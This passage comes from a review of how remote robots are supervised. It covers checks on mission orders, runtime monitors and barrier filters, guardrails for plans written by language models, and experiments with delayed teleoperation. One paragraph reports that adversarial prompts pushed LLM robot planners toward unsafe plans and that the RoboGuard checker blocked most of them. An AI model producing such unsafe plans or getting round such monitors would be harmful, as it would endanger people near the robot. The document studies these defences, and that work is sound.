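Parts of the method have been used at sea. Phoenix carried out missions in Monterey Bay, and Aries later ran missions there with branches for success and failure. But Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that neither vehicle had ethical constraints. The third outcome, which they regard as the main advance, came later and ran only in simulation.

The simulations were also incomplete. By 2020 the group had executed the sailor-overboard mission in eight phases, with a person supplying the outcomes, and had laid out all four missions in its simulator. It had not yet demonstrated the full method on every mission or automated the exhaustive tests, and it recommended field experiments. A year later, *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman and Blais, 2021) reported that the group was still "building to perform field experimentation". The demonstration on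 the school's project page is a simulation playback. The sea trials are therefore evidence that a robot can follow a branching plan, and the simulations are evidence that people can write constraints into one. Neither has shown whether a robot at sea notices in time that it is about to break a constraint.

### Words and things

The main weakness of the argument for logic checks is that they rely on what people have entered in the ontology. An order to stay 1,000 metres from surface vessels passes the check if someone has entered that the vehicle has a sensor able to test this. The check can't establish that the sonar will pick up a wooden fishing boat in a rough sea.

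The exhaustive test has the same limitation, because a person types in the outcomes, which are always correct. On a real mission, the robot has to judge whether it has found the sailor or a floating lifejacket. If it judges the outcome of each goal correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get at least one outcome wrong in about one in twenty five-goal missions. It may then follow a branch meant for a different situation while still behaving as the proof guarantees.

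The group replies that it would only give a robot tasks it had qualified for, and that qualifying would include tests designed to provoke the robot into breaking its constraints. This is the right kind of answer, but the 2020 report only recommends such a process and doesn't describe a robot that has been through it. The group also replies that a failure inside a goal doesn't harm the mission as a whole, because the graph has a branch for failure. That works when the robot knows it has failed, but not when it wrongly reports success.

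The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* also says that telling friend from foe is much simpler at sea than on land. This is plausible for the open ocean, where there are few objects and usually some time to look at them. It is less reassuring in the hospital-ship mission, where the enemy attacks the identification itself. In a 2016 table of military constraints, the school lists the identification of contacts as already available in other command systems, but the robot may well need the communication link to reach some of them.

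### The specification gap

A robot that recognises everything correctly can still do the wrong thing if its orders don't suit the situation. The specification gap is the difference between the orders given and the orders their author would have wanted in the situation that arises.

Brutzman and colleagues found a possible mistake in their own orders for the five-goal mission, even though the orders were valid and the program executed them perfectly. If the robot searches area A without success, it goes on to area B. But if the search succeeds and the robot then fails to get a sample, it goes straight home. It is unclear why the robot shouldn't try area B in that case too, or why it should carry on after getting a sample if that was the purpose. They couldn't tell whether the original orders were wrong, and concluded that only a higher authority could answer.

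The method helped them notice, because reading through each branch forces people to ask whether they really want it. This may be more useful than the logical check, but it only works for situations that the graph mentions. For example, a robot with orders to track a lifeboat might find two lifeboats drifting apart, which no branch covers. At best the robot treats this as an exception and waits for instructions, which is a poor choice if the link is down and people are in the water. The checks can also miss wrong numbers. If a planner means to set a maximum depth of 50 metres but types 75, both values are legal, so the error will pass every check unless someone remembers the intended figure.

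The comparison with naval command is weakest here. Brutzman and colleagues liken their method to mission command, the US military practice of giving subordinates a purpose and leaving the details to them. When the link fails, human crews close the specification gap by using their initiative to do what the commander would have wanted. The group's robots aren't trusted to improvise, so their orders spell out each branch. This makes them more predictable than a crew, which is an advantage, but it also removes the initiative that makes it safe to send a crew away with incomplete orders.

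In the act-or-wait model, p is the chance that an instruction is wrong. Checking lowers the part of p that comes from typing errors, missing branches and tasks the vehicle can't perform, but not the part that comes from events nobody foresaw. Checking is therefore very valuable on missions where most wrong instructions are of the first sort. That is probably true of a survey of a mapped stretch of seabed, but probably not of a fight with an opponent who is trying to create unforeseen situations.

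### Permission without a link

At the third and fourth levels, a person has to confirm the robot's identification of a target and authorise the attack. The link is also most likely to fail at these levels. The pirate mission allows for a loss of communication, and the fourth level assumes an enemy who interferes with it. So the hardest missions seem to depend on a working communication link, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

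The group answers that supervisors can authorise actions "either in real-time or in advance", as Brutzman and Blais put it. Advance authorisation works for some decisions. For example, a commander can decide on Monday that the robot may fire warning flares on Wednesday. But nobody can confirm that a particular ship is hostile before anyone has seen it. A commander can at most approve attacks on anything that meets a description. The robot then faces the recognition problem again, because it has to decide whether a ship meets that description with no person to catch a mistake.

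Alternatively, the robot can attack only if permission arrives, as in the successful version of the hospital-ship mission. This is consistent with the claim that supervision doesn't need constant contact, because the supervisor's decision to forbid attacks without permission still holds during an outage. However, an enemy can then stop the robot from attacking by jamming the link, and the robot can't help a merchant crew under attack by pirates while the link is down. Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends on the mission, which is a judgment that a logic checker can't make.

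The problem is much smaller for lifesaving missions, because a robot that waits for permission to follow any lifeboat may lose them all, whereas following the wrong one for an hour wastes only that hour. For these missions, I find the group's position convincing that supervisors should set a sensible default, check it, and let the robot go.

### Plans written by language models

All of this assumes that a person wrote the orders. The group has firmly opposed using artificial intelligence at the top level of a mission, arguing that nobody can predict its reasoning well enough to take responsibility for it, but accepts learned components inside individual goals. Engineers have since begun to let language models write the plans. The checks don't depend on who wrote the plan, so in principle they could work just as well on a machine's. Plans written by a machine can also be tested in a simulator,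 as NASA did when it ran AI-planned Mars drives on a simulated rover before sending the commands.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a checker for such plans. People first write general safety rules. A separate, trusted language model applies the rules to the robot's surroundings and translates them into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always, never or eventually happen, such as "never enter the storeroom". An algorithm then compares the plan with these statements and changes it as little as possible to remove any violation. In experiments with prompts designed to make the planner misbehave, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans carried out from 92% to below 2.5%.

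RoboGuard thus stopped about 97% of the unsafe plans that would otherwise have gone ahead, more than the 90% assumed for the check in the act-or-wait example. But those plans broke rules that somebody had written. Tests of AgentSpec, a rule checker by Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), suggest how much depends on the rules. Each rule names an event, a condition to test and a response, such as blocking the action. With rules written by people, AgentSpec stopped every hazardous action in the robot tasks. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model seldom raised a false alarm, but they caught only about 71% of the hazards. Newer models would presumably do better, but if a machine writes both the plan and the rules, the specification gap returns and is harder to see, because no person has had to think through either.

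Language models also make the requirement of consistent clarity harder to meet. If an officer approves a plan that a model wrote and the model then revises it during an outage, the robot is no longer following the orders the officer read. The robot must either keep to the approved plan, even where it has gaps, or have the checker on board to check revisions.

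## Limits enforced on the robot itself

Whether or not a robot can revise its plan, it also needs limits that hold while it carries the plan out. The arithmetic of stopping shows why these limits belong on the robot. From the moment a hazard appears, a moving robot needs a distance of

v·T + v²/(2b)

to stop, where v is its speed, T the time before the brakes come on and b the deceleration. At 10 metres per second, with a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, braking alone takes 10 metres. An onboard computer that reacts in 0.1 seconds adds 1 metre, for a total of 11. A remote stop that takes half a second adds 5, for a total of 15. If the link goes down for 3 seconds just as the hazard appears, the robot needs 40 metres.

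The formula also gives the highest speed at which a robot can stop within the range of its sensors. A robot that detects obstacles 15 metres away can drive at 11.8 metres per second with the onboard stop and at 10 with the remote stop, but at only 4.4 if the remote stop has to allow for a 3-second outage. The onboard stop is therefore a modest improvement on a good link, but lets the robot drive nearly three times as fast on a link with such outages.

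### A monitor and a backup

The software that steers a modern robot is often too complicated to prove safe, particularly if it includes a neural network. Runtime assurance gets around this by adding a simple, trusted monitor that overrides the complex controller before it breaks a constraint. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain the best-known version, called the Simplex architecture. It repeats four steps many times a second:

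1. The main controller, which nobody has to trust, proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where the robot will be a moment later if it obeys.
3. The monitor checks whether a trusted backup controller could still keep the robot within its limits from there.
4. If it could, the command goes to the motors unchanged. If not, the backup takes over.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) condenses the switching rule into one line:

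command sent = proposed command if the predicted state is safe, otherwise backup command

A robot's state is safe only if the robot can still avoid breaking a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't brake in time. For a robot driving towards a wall, the monitor therefore has to check that the braking distance, v²/(2b), is no longer than the distance left, where v is the speed and b is the braking deceleration. If the robot starts in a state that passes this test, it will never hit the wall, because the monitor only allows steps that end in such a state, and the robot can brake in time from any of them. The proof doesn't depend on the main controller, so engineers can replace the controller without repeating the proof, as long as their model of the brakes is right.

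An engineer can work out the safe states in advance for a simple case, such as a car approaching a wall. For more complicated machines, the computer can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre at every step and check that it ends somewhere safe. According to Hobbs and colleagues, safe regions computed in advance are often much smaller than they need to be, so the monitor interferes too early, while simulations become less accurate the further ahead they reach. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a similar trade-off between computing time and excessive caution.

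In the best-known success of runtime assurance, the untrusted controller was a human. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly 9g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, in another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The radio link was working and the instructor gave the right order, but the student could not obey it. Auto GCAS has only this one manoeuvre, which engineers could check thoroughly beforehand.

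### Correcting a command

A Simplex monitor either leaves a command alone or replaces it completely, which can be rough on the machine. Control barrier functions allow a gentler correction. Suppose a robot is driving towards a line that it must not cross. Let d be its distance from the line and u its speed towards it. The rule is

u ≤ αd

where α determines how late the robot slows down. With α at 0.5 per second, the robot may approach at 5 metres per second from 10 metres away, at 1 metre per second from 2 metres away, and not at all once it reaches the line. Even if it always drives as fast as the rule allows, the remaining distance shrinks like e^(−αt) and never reaches zero. The corrected command is simply

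u = min(requested speed, αd)

If the supervisor requests 3 metres per second when the robot is 10 metres from the line, the robot drives at that speed. At 4 metres, it slows to 2 metres per second. A supervisor whose picture is several seconds old can therefore keep requesting 3 metres per second without sending the robot over the line.

In general, engineers replace d with a function h that is positive inside the limits and zero at their edge, and require dh/dt to stay at or above −αh. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed this approach with cars in mind. If there are several limits or several motors, the computer looks for the command that satisfies every condition and is closest to the one requested. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) describes this as the smallest change to an existing controller that guarantees safety.

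The example assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. If it has the brakes from the stopping-distance example and α is 2 instead of 0.5, a robot approaching at 10 metres per second can keep that speed until it is 5 metres from the line. To keep obeying the rule from there, it would have to decelerate at 20 metres per second squared, four times what its brakes can manage. It needs 10 metres to stop, so it crosses the line even though it obeyed the rule up to the 5-metre point. With α at 0.5, it starts slowing 20 metres away and the brakes are just strong enough.

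A designer therefore has to show that a safe command is available in every state the rule allows. Hobbs and colleagues make this a condition of the guarantee, and extra limits can make that condition harder to meet. For example, an aircraft may reach a point where it can stay above its minimum speed, below its maximum height or outside a no-fly zone, but can't do all three at once.

### Tests on real robots

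These methods have worked on real machines in small recent experiments. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes the simplest limit, used on a four-wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites. Ordinary navigation software drives the robot. A separate program monitors the laser scanner and requests a stop if anything comes within 5 centimetres. A third program, between the navigation software and the motors, then replaces every speed command with zero.

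Benjumea and colleagues proved two properties of this design. If the monitoring program registers that the robot is too close to something, it will eventually register that the robot has stopped, and whenever it requests a stop, the outgoing commands are zero. They then ran a three-stop inspection tour in a simulated nuclear store, where the monitor intervened so often that they had to adjust the navigation software. In the laboratory, they moved cones and barrels from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving, and it stopped each time.

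The word "eventually" seriously weakens the proof, because a robot that stops after hitting a barrel also satisfies it. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover timing and leave that to future work. With the brakes and 0.1-second reaction from the stopping-distance example, a robot could stop within 5 centimetres only if it were moving slower than about 0.37 metres per second, roughly a quarter of walking pace. The monitor and the navigation software also share a scanner and a computer, so neither detects an obstacle that the scanner misses. The team wants to separate the two systems in later versions.

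A limit can also keep a machine safe without getting in its operator's way. In *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* (Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues, 2025), a person steered a robot arm holding a 19-millimetre peg through passages 32 millimetres wide. Chaubey and colleagues had already computed the states from which a safe command would always be available, and a filter kept the arm within them. The filter allowed for position errors of up to 3 millimetres, which left about 3.5 millimetres of clearance on each side. The peg didn't touch the walls in any of the five trials.

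They also asked 66 people to steer a simulated robot through a maze, with and without the filter. With the filter, nobody hit a wall and people finished faster, even when the researchers excluded the time that unassisted drivers lost to collisions. Participants also said that the robot followed their actions more accurately with the filter, although it sometimes changed those actions. But people who used the filter first were slower when they later drove without it, and one participant reported taking shorter and more aggressive routes with the filter on. If supervisors come to rely on a limit in this way, its failures become more dangerous.

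Chaubey and colleagues argue that the filter would keep a robot safe despite communication delay if it ran on the robot itself. Their claim follows from the design, since the filter never waits for a message, but they didn't test it on an unreliable link. The filter requires an accurate linear model of how the robot moves.

*Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed record of a filter in use. An operator wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled the arms of a humanoid robot in front of two switches on a wall. The robot had to operate one switch with a tool on its wrist and keep at least 5 centimetres from the other. A barrier function, applied about 50 times a second, let the tool use up at most 35% of the remaining margin in each cycle.

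The operator made 12 attempts, six with the robot standing in each of two positions. In each attempt, the operator tried to work the correct switch and then deliberately pushed the tool towards the wrong one. The robot completed 10 of the 12 switching operations and made no accidental contact. Both failures came after the operator had changed the target, and the operator attributed them to the arm's limited reach. The filter altered 8.45% of eligible control cycles in the first position and 26.78% in the second. Liu and colleagues think the share was higher in the second position because the tool started 12 centimetres from the wrong switch instead of 28. The robot's position may therefore affect how much a filter interferes as much as the operator's steering does.

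Twelve attempts without an accident can't rule out an accident rate as high as one in five. The switches also carried no current. In a separate simulation, the same commands could be run with and without a filter. A more elaborate version of the filter completed all nine runs safely, while raw teleoperation completed five of nine. The real arm also lagged slightly behind its commands, so the measured gap fell to 49.04 millimetres although the commanded gap never fell below 50. A margin has to cover this kind of lag as well as errors in the robot's map.

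### What a robot can measure

These limits all concern distance, speed or position, which a robot can measure on board. Enforcing them reliably depends on the quality of those measurements, which varies a lot.

| Limit | What the robot measures | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Its own clock | Very little |
| Speed | Wheel rotation or movement past the ground | Wheels spin on loose soil |
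| Force | Load on a joint or current in a motor | Contact on a part without a sensor |
| Energy | Charge left and rate of use | A headwind makes the return more costly |
| Area | Position, from satellites or landmarks | Jamming, or drift underwater and underground |
| Distance to obstacles | Laser, sonar or camera | Glass, dust, an outdated map |
| No harm to bystanders | Nothing directly | The robot has to recognise people and predict what they will do |

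*Energy Sufficiency in Unknown Environments via Control Barrier Functions* (2023) applies the barrier method to keeping a robot from running out of energy, which is useful when the robot has to get home without help. A rule such as "do not harm a bystander" is much harder to enforce, because the robot would have to recognise a person, predict where they will go, and work out whether its own action will hurt them.

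Designers usually replace such a rule with one based on something the robot can measure, such as staying below walking pace within three metres of anything that moves. The robot then slows down near a swaying branch but not near a person lying still, who in a collapsed building may be the person it was sent to find.

Some of the information a limit depends on comes from people rather than the robot's surroundings. The humanoid's filter keeps the tool away from whichever switch the operator hasn't chosen, including the right one if the operator chooses wrongly. Constraints written into mission orders depend on people in the same way.

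Maps can also go out of date. Liu and colleagues simulated a control panel that had turned by 5 degrees since the robot mapped it. The filter still prevented unsafe contact, but the robot could no longer press the button. An operator can tell the robot to make a new map while the link is up, but during an outage the robot would have to notice the error by itself.

### When a learned model plans the work

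Onboard limits become more important when a learned model chooses the robot's actions. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveys robots that use foundation models, which are trained on broad data and reused for many tasks. It describes a design in which people propose and approve tasks, the model works out what to do, and a monitor on the robot can reject or interrupt the model's actions. The supervisor still chooses the task, but the monitor makes the quick decision to stop. The designer has to specify who can approve and cancel a task, what the robot reports back, and what it may do alone when help doesn't arrive in time.

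In one experiment, astronauts on the International Space Station chose tasks for a robot on Earth, which planned and carried them out itself. Another system, KnowNo, asks a person for help when more than one next step still looks reasonable. Its statistical guarantee covers only choices between steps in situations like those used to calibrate it. It doesn't cover a gripper that slips while carrying out the right step, so something else has to detect the slip. In ground trials of a third system, SpaceMind, one of six inspection runs ended in a collision, which Wang and colleagues take as a reason to keep monitoring after the robot has accepted a command.

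A large model can also be slow enough to cause the kind of delay that onboard control was supposed to avoid. In one test in the survey, a model called Cosmos Policy took 0.95 seconds to compute its next actions, then carried out two seconds' worth of them before using a new observation. By the end, the robot was acting on information nearly three seconds old. That test used robot arms, but a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second would have travelled almost 30 metres in that time, about as far as during the 3-second outage. A delay from an onboard processor adds about as much to the stopping distance as an equal delay from a radio link, so the limits have to run in a faster loop that doesn't wait for the model.

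The monitor needs information about the robot's physics, though not about how the model works. Wang and colleagues describe a ground test in which a backup controller kept a simulated spacecraft pointing within set limits. The guarantee that it would stay within them depended on a model of the spacecraft's motion, known limits on its actuators and bounded disturbances. When a robot grabs a tumbling satellite, the robot's effective mass and motion change on contact, so a backup controller that worked during the approach may no longer work.

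### When a limit blocks the right action

The usual backup is to stop the robot. Benjumea and colleagues point out that stopping their robot doesn't guarantee a safe state, since it may stop next to a hazard such as radiation, which could keep damaging its electronics. The override also blocks commands to reverse while the stop signal lasts.

Other machines need a different backup. Hobbs and colleagues suggest a safe circle for a fixed-wing aircraft and a safe orbit for a spacecraft. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes a small satellite, InnoCube, with a monitor that would end active control if a limit was broken and let the satellite drift until an operator reset it. The monitor never had to intervene. Drifting was a reasonable backup because the satellite could still generate enough power while tumbling. A robot gripping another spacecraft might need to hold on or back away instead.

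*Robust Vision-based Goal-Reaching Control for Mobile Robots Using a Hierarchical Learning Framework* (Heydari Shahna, Mustalahti and Mattila, 2026) describes a 6,000-kilogram robot with a learned planner. If the robot's monitor detects a fault or an inconsistent position, the robot brakes and then switches to a safe-return mode. In experiments on asphalt and loose soil, it recovered by itself after the team injected faults. Returning is a good backup if the way back is still clear and the robot still knows roughly where it is.

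Limits can also conflict. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area, one approach in the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues is to deal with the more critical danger first, even if the aircraft then crosses the boundary. This is sensible, but someone has to rank the dangers beforehand, because an operator can't make that choice during the flight if the link is down.

In the humanoid experiment, a limit left the robot stuck on one attempt. The tool moved past the edge of the box that represented the wrong switch in the robot's map. The filter could no longer calculate a safe command, so it held the arm still. With nothing changing, the filter failed the same way another 3,069 times. The hold lasted 61.38 seconds, until the operator requested a return to the starting position. Liu and colleagues note that their system has no time limit on a hold and no automatic recovery.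 On Mars, the same hold would have lasted at least 25 minutes because of the round-trip signal delay, or about half a day if Earth had just set.

This is the loss W from the act-or-wait model, here caused by a false stop. A bad link therefore makes onboard limits more valuable but also increases the loss from each of their mistakes. An onboard limit is most justified when the robot can measure the hazard well and false stops are rare, or when W is small.

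The designers of Auto GCAS were so concerned about false alarms that they ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, then used the results to make the system wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained. Pilots can also switch the system off, and one warned that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to do so.

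A distant robot can't have quite the same off switch for its limits. If the supervisor can lift a limit by radio, the command won't arrive during an outage, and an attacker who can forge commands may be able to lift it too. If nobody can lift the limit, it protects against forged commands but also blocks a supervisor who has a good reason to cross it.

Designers can decide some exceptions in advance. A held arm could retreat after ten seconds if its path is clear. Exceptions are harder when they depend on what the robot recognises. Suppose a rescue robot must stay out of rooms hotter than 60 degrees unless it hears someone calling for help. The robot can enforce the temperature limit with a thermometer, but the exception works only if it can tell a person's voice from a radio.

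## Laboratory experiments with delayed operators

When a robot can't tell a person's voice from a radio, a remote operator has to do so using whatever information the link delivers. Since the early 1960s, engineers have measured how well people work through a delay.

### Move and wait

The first experiments took place at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, asked people to pick up a small block with a remote gripper that copied their hand movements up to 3.2 seconds late. The gripper could only move in two directions and close its jaws. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, studied more complex tasks.

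Most operators hit on the same method without any instruction. They made a move, stopped, waited until they saw the result, and only then made the next move. This is now called move-and-wait. Besides preventing the weaving that comes from steering continuously through a delay, it makes the total time easy to predict:

time with delay = time without delay + number of waits × (round-trip delay + reaction time)

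A task that takes 20 seconds without delay and includes six waits takes about 38 seconds at a delay of 3 seconds, not counting reaction time. If the operator needs 0.2 seconds to react after each wait, the total is a little over 39 seconds.

Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, tested whether this held for a more capable arm, which followed all the movements of the operator's own arm and hand. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and placed a plate over a peg in a total of 360 trials, half with a 3.5-second delay. One video recorder recorded the picture and a second, 26 inches further along the same tape, played it back to create the delay. Every student adopted move-and-wait, and the time again rose linearly with the number of waits.

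The delay made the tasks take about ten times as long. The slowdown was far greater than in the example above because the tasks were short and involved many waits. A five-second task with 13 waits takes about 50 seconds.

The delay impaired precise movements most. The peg was half an inch thick, and the hole in the plate was either 1 inch or 5/8 of an inch wide. The size of the hole made no significant difference to the time the students needed to position the plate without the delay, but the smaller hole took significantly longer with it. The students also had trouble keeping still while they waited, since even breathing moved the arm, and Black recommended a brake. Sometimes they pressed the gripper into the table and lost several cycles before they noticed.

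Sheridan explains in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that applying a continuous, delayed contact force to the operator's controlling hand makes the system unstable. Showing the force on a screen is safer.

McCandlish (1967), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, tried longer delays. Three people, including McCandlish, used a pair of simulated fingers to put a block into a hole. Each made ten successful runs at each delay. The averages across the three are:

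| Delay (s) | Average time (s) | Time added by the delay (s) | Time added per second of delay (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.5 | – | – |
| 3.2 | 122.1 | 37.6 | 11.7 |
| 8.0 | 179.9 | 95.4 | 11.9 |
| 12.8 | 259.1 | 174.6 | 13.6 |

The last column would be constant if people always waited the same number of times, and it nearly is for delays up to 8 seconds. It rises at 12.8 seconds, probably because people split the job into smaller moves. They sent about 30 commands per run at that delay, compared with 21 when there was no delay.

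McCandlish also imitated a low-bandwidth link by showing the picture for only 0.6 seconds out of every 4.3, and concluded that this did not seem to impair performance. With a light block and a delay of 3.2 seconds, the number of commands barely changed, from 20.2 to 20.9, but the average time rose from 90 to 114 seconds. Participants had been told to use few commands and not to hurry, so the conclusion is fair given those instructions, but the extra 24 seconds would matter to a supervisor whose robot was running low on battery. An experienced participant did equally well with still and moving pictures.

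### Fewer waits

Engineers can't shorten the delay to the Moon, so the only way to save much time is to reduce the number of waits. Suppose the robot in the 20-second example can use its own touch sensors to close its gripper on the block and lower it into place, which leaves two waits instead of six. With a 3-second delay, the task then takes 26 seconds instead of 38. At the average round-trip delay to Mars, removing those four waits saves an hour and 40 minutes.

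The delay experiments led to supervisory control. Sheridan says his 1967 work with Ferrell showed that supervisory control offers a way around the delay. He adds that it helps even on a perfect link, when a robot has to react faster than a person can to avoid a collision or keep from dropping an object.

McCandlish built an early version in which the operator could call up three automatic routines, one to grasp and lift the block, one to search for the hole, and one to lower the block and let go. The results were less impressive than one would expect from the arithmetic. The routines helped when the task was hard to do by direct control, but they took more training, and they reduced the strain of watching more than they saved time. The operators also tended to want a picture while a routine was running, to reassure themselves that it was doing what they had intended, so supervision may still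 require bandwidth even when the robot needs no help.

### How much delay is too much

Drivers and surgeons can't always stop and wait, so researchers have looked for the delay at which continuous control breaks down. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, had ten people steer a simulated robot along a route while a computer delayed their commands by up to 500 milliseconds. As the delay grew, the drivers slowed down but still strayed further from the route. Delay accounted for 67% of the variation in speed and 81% of the variation in accuracy that wasn't due to stable differences between drivers. Both measures first got significantly worse at delays between 200 and 300 milliseconds, while the drivers' brain activity changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 milliseconds.

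Chen and colleagues also suggest 400 milliseconds as a maximum allowable delay, because they found no significant change between 400 and 500. I don't think this follows. Their 95% interval for the loss of speed between 400 and 500 runs from −0.009 to 0.047, which largely overlaps the interval of 0.008 to 0.056 between 200 and 300. Ten people are too few to distinguish a plateau from a continuing decline. Even a real plateau would only mean that the driving had stopped getting worse.

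*Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) reports a sharper limit, based on 180 simulated drives by a lane-keeping program. The program stayed in its lane reliably when the video was less than 150 milliseconds late, but its performance collapsed between 150 and 225 milliseconds. Extra delay on the commands made the collapse happen sooner. People, however, managed to drive the Luxembourg car with a video delay in that range. A person who notices a delay can slow down, as Chen's drivers did.

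Driving slowly doesn't always make up for delay. In *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026), a small vehicle drove on a banked road at 1.2 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, with a delay of 500 milliseconds. Without automatic steering assistance, its inner wheel ended up an average of 15 centimetres over the lane border in three trials. The vehicle travels 60 centimetres during that delay. A car at 30 km/h travels the same distance in 72 milliseconds, so a delay threshold in milliseconds means little without a speed and a margin for error.

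Results from remote surgery are more encouraging. In 2001, surgeons in New York used a robot to remove the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg, with a delay of 155 milliseconds. A Canadian programme later performed 22 operations between two hospitals 400 kilometres apart, with delays of 135 to 140 milliseconds and no major complications during surgery. Twenty-two operations are too few to rule out a major complication rate of one in eight. A surgical team also stood beside the patient each time.

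The limit itself is much less clear. Surgeons who operated on a pig through an adjustable delay judged the limit of safety to be about 330 milliseconds, but did not measure it. In a laboratory test, eight people used a surgical robot to pass rods through hoops and needles through dots, and delays of up to 600 milliseconds did not significantly change their average times. Estimates of the limit in surgery range from 250 milliseconds to one second, depending on the task and the robot.

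### Varying delays and predicted pictures

Those eight people took longer when the delays came in random order than when they rose step by step. Twelve men who steered a robot arm through a course of eight gates, with added delays of up to 2.5 seconds, also made larger errors and took longer paths when the order was random. This supports the idea that people can adapt to a delay they expect. In both experiments, though, the delay stayed much the same during each run. On a mobile network it can jump in the middle of a bend, which is presumably worse, but neither these experiments nor the recent driving studies tested this.

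If the delay is steady, a predictive display can hide part of it. The display sends each command to both the real robot and a simulated copy, and draws the copy over the delayed video, for example as a stick figure of the arm, so the operator sees at once where the arm will end up. Sheridan reports that this makes operators more confident in each move and saves several cycles of moving and waiting. In a driving simulator experiment, thirty people steered a vehicle through a transmission delay at 2 to 5 miles an hour over flat and uneven ground. They followed the road better with a predictor at every speed and on every type of ground.

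The display predicts what the robot will do, but its model of everything else is usually much poorer. It will show the gripper reaching the block even if someone has moved the block since the last picture. A varying delay also makes it harder to know how far ahead to predict, and during an outage the prediction grows less accurate because no new pictures arrive to correct it.

Sheridan describes another use for the same simulation. The operator can try a manoeuvre on the simulated robot, repeat it until it works, and only then send the commands to the real one. This is like checking orders before the robot leaves, but for one manoeuvre at a time, and it still works when the delay is far too long for steering. *Space teleoperation through time delay* (Sheridan, 1993) reviews thirty years of this research. By then, the options for supervisory control ranged from a robot that adjusts its own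 stiffness when it touches something to much higher levels of automation.

### Leaving a robot alone

A supervisor with several robots has to ignore most of them most of the time. Crandall and Goodrich, in *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, treat this as a kind of delay. When the supervisor turns from robot A to robot B, robot A waits for its next instruction as it would on a slow link, except that the supervisor chooses the delay.

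Plotting a robot's effectiveness against the time since it last received attention gives a different curve for each level of autonomy. For a teleoperated robot, the curve starts high and drops almost straight down. For a fully autonomous robot, it is flat but lower, because the robot can do fewer kinds of task. The curve for a robot that follows waypoints lies in between. The neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level.

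Crandall and Goodrich built robots meant to have longer neglect times. The robot chose its direction from eight votes, one for the direction the operator requested and seven from its sonar sensors. A separate rule excluded any direction that would soon take the robot out of the space its sonars showed to be clear. The curves, however, are sketches rather than measurements.

The neglect time limits how many robots one person can look after. If each robot needs a minute of attention and can then manage alone for four, a person can serve five of them in rotation. In general,

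number of robots ≤ 1 + neglect time / attention time

An outage is neglect that the supervisor didn't choose. Suppose the link to all five robots fails for six minutes. The robot that was due for attention has already been alone for four minutes, so it has been alone for ten by the time the link returns. The others then have to queue, and each of them will also have been alone for ten minutes when its turn comes. To keep every robot within its neglect time, the supervisor has to leave some slack:

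number of robots ≤ 1 + (neglect time − longest outage) / attention time

The same supervisor can look after three robots instead of five when outages last up to two minutes. If outages last longer than four minutes, the supervisor cannot look after even one, and engineers have to improve the robot's ability to operate alone before considering staffing levels. Outage length also limits how many vehicles the remote staff of robotaxi fleets can supervise.

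If anything, the formula understates the harm from outages. A supervisor who chooses to neglect a robot can pick one that is crossing an empty field, and that robot can still call for help. An outage may begin while a robot is in the middle of a road, and the robot cannot call for help until the link returns.

In *Human-Guided Management of Collaborating Unmanned Vehicles in Degraded Communication Environments*, Southern (2010) simulated a team of unmanned vehicles at MIT that searched an area, tracked what they found and destroyed hostile targets. Southern varied how late messages arrived and which vehicles could communicate with each other. Search performance fell slightly at first but didn't fall further as the links got worse. Tracking and destroying targets got steadily worse as delays grew, especially when the vehicles had fewer connections. This difference makes sense because targets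 can move while messages are delayed, but the search area stays in place. Southern also tested whether the supervisor could make up the losses by revising the plan more often, and found no evidence that this helped.

Southern used a computer model in place of a human supervisor in these runs, to test more conditions than volunteers could sit through. The model's response times were fitted to an earlier experiment with real people, and its results were statistically indistinguishable from theirs, but that experiment studied workload rather than bad links. Ferrell's operators changed their whole way of working when they met a delay. A model fitted to people on a good link can't develop a new strategy such as move-and-wait, so it may well exaggerate how badly people would do. It may also make them look better than they would be, because it doesn't reproduce the impatience that could lead a person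 to approve something based on an old picture.

### Supervising from orbit

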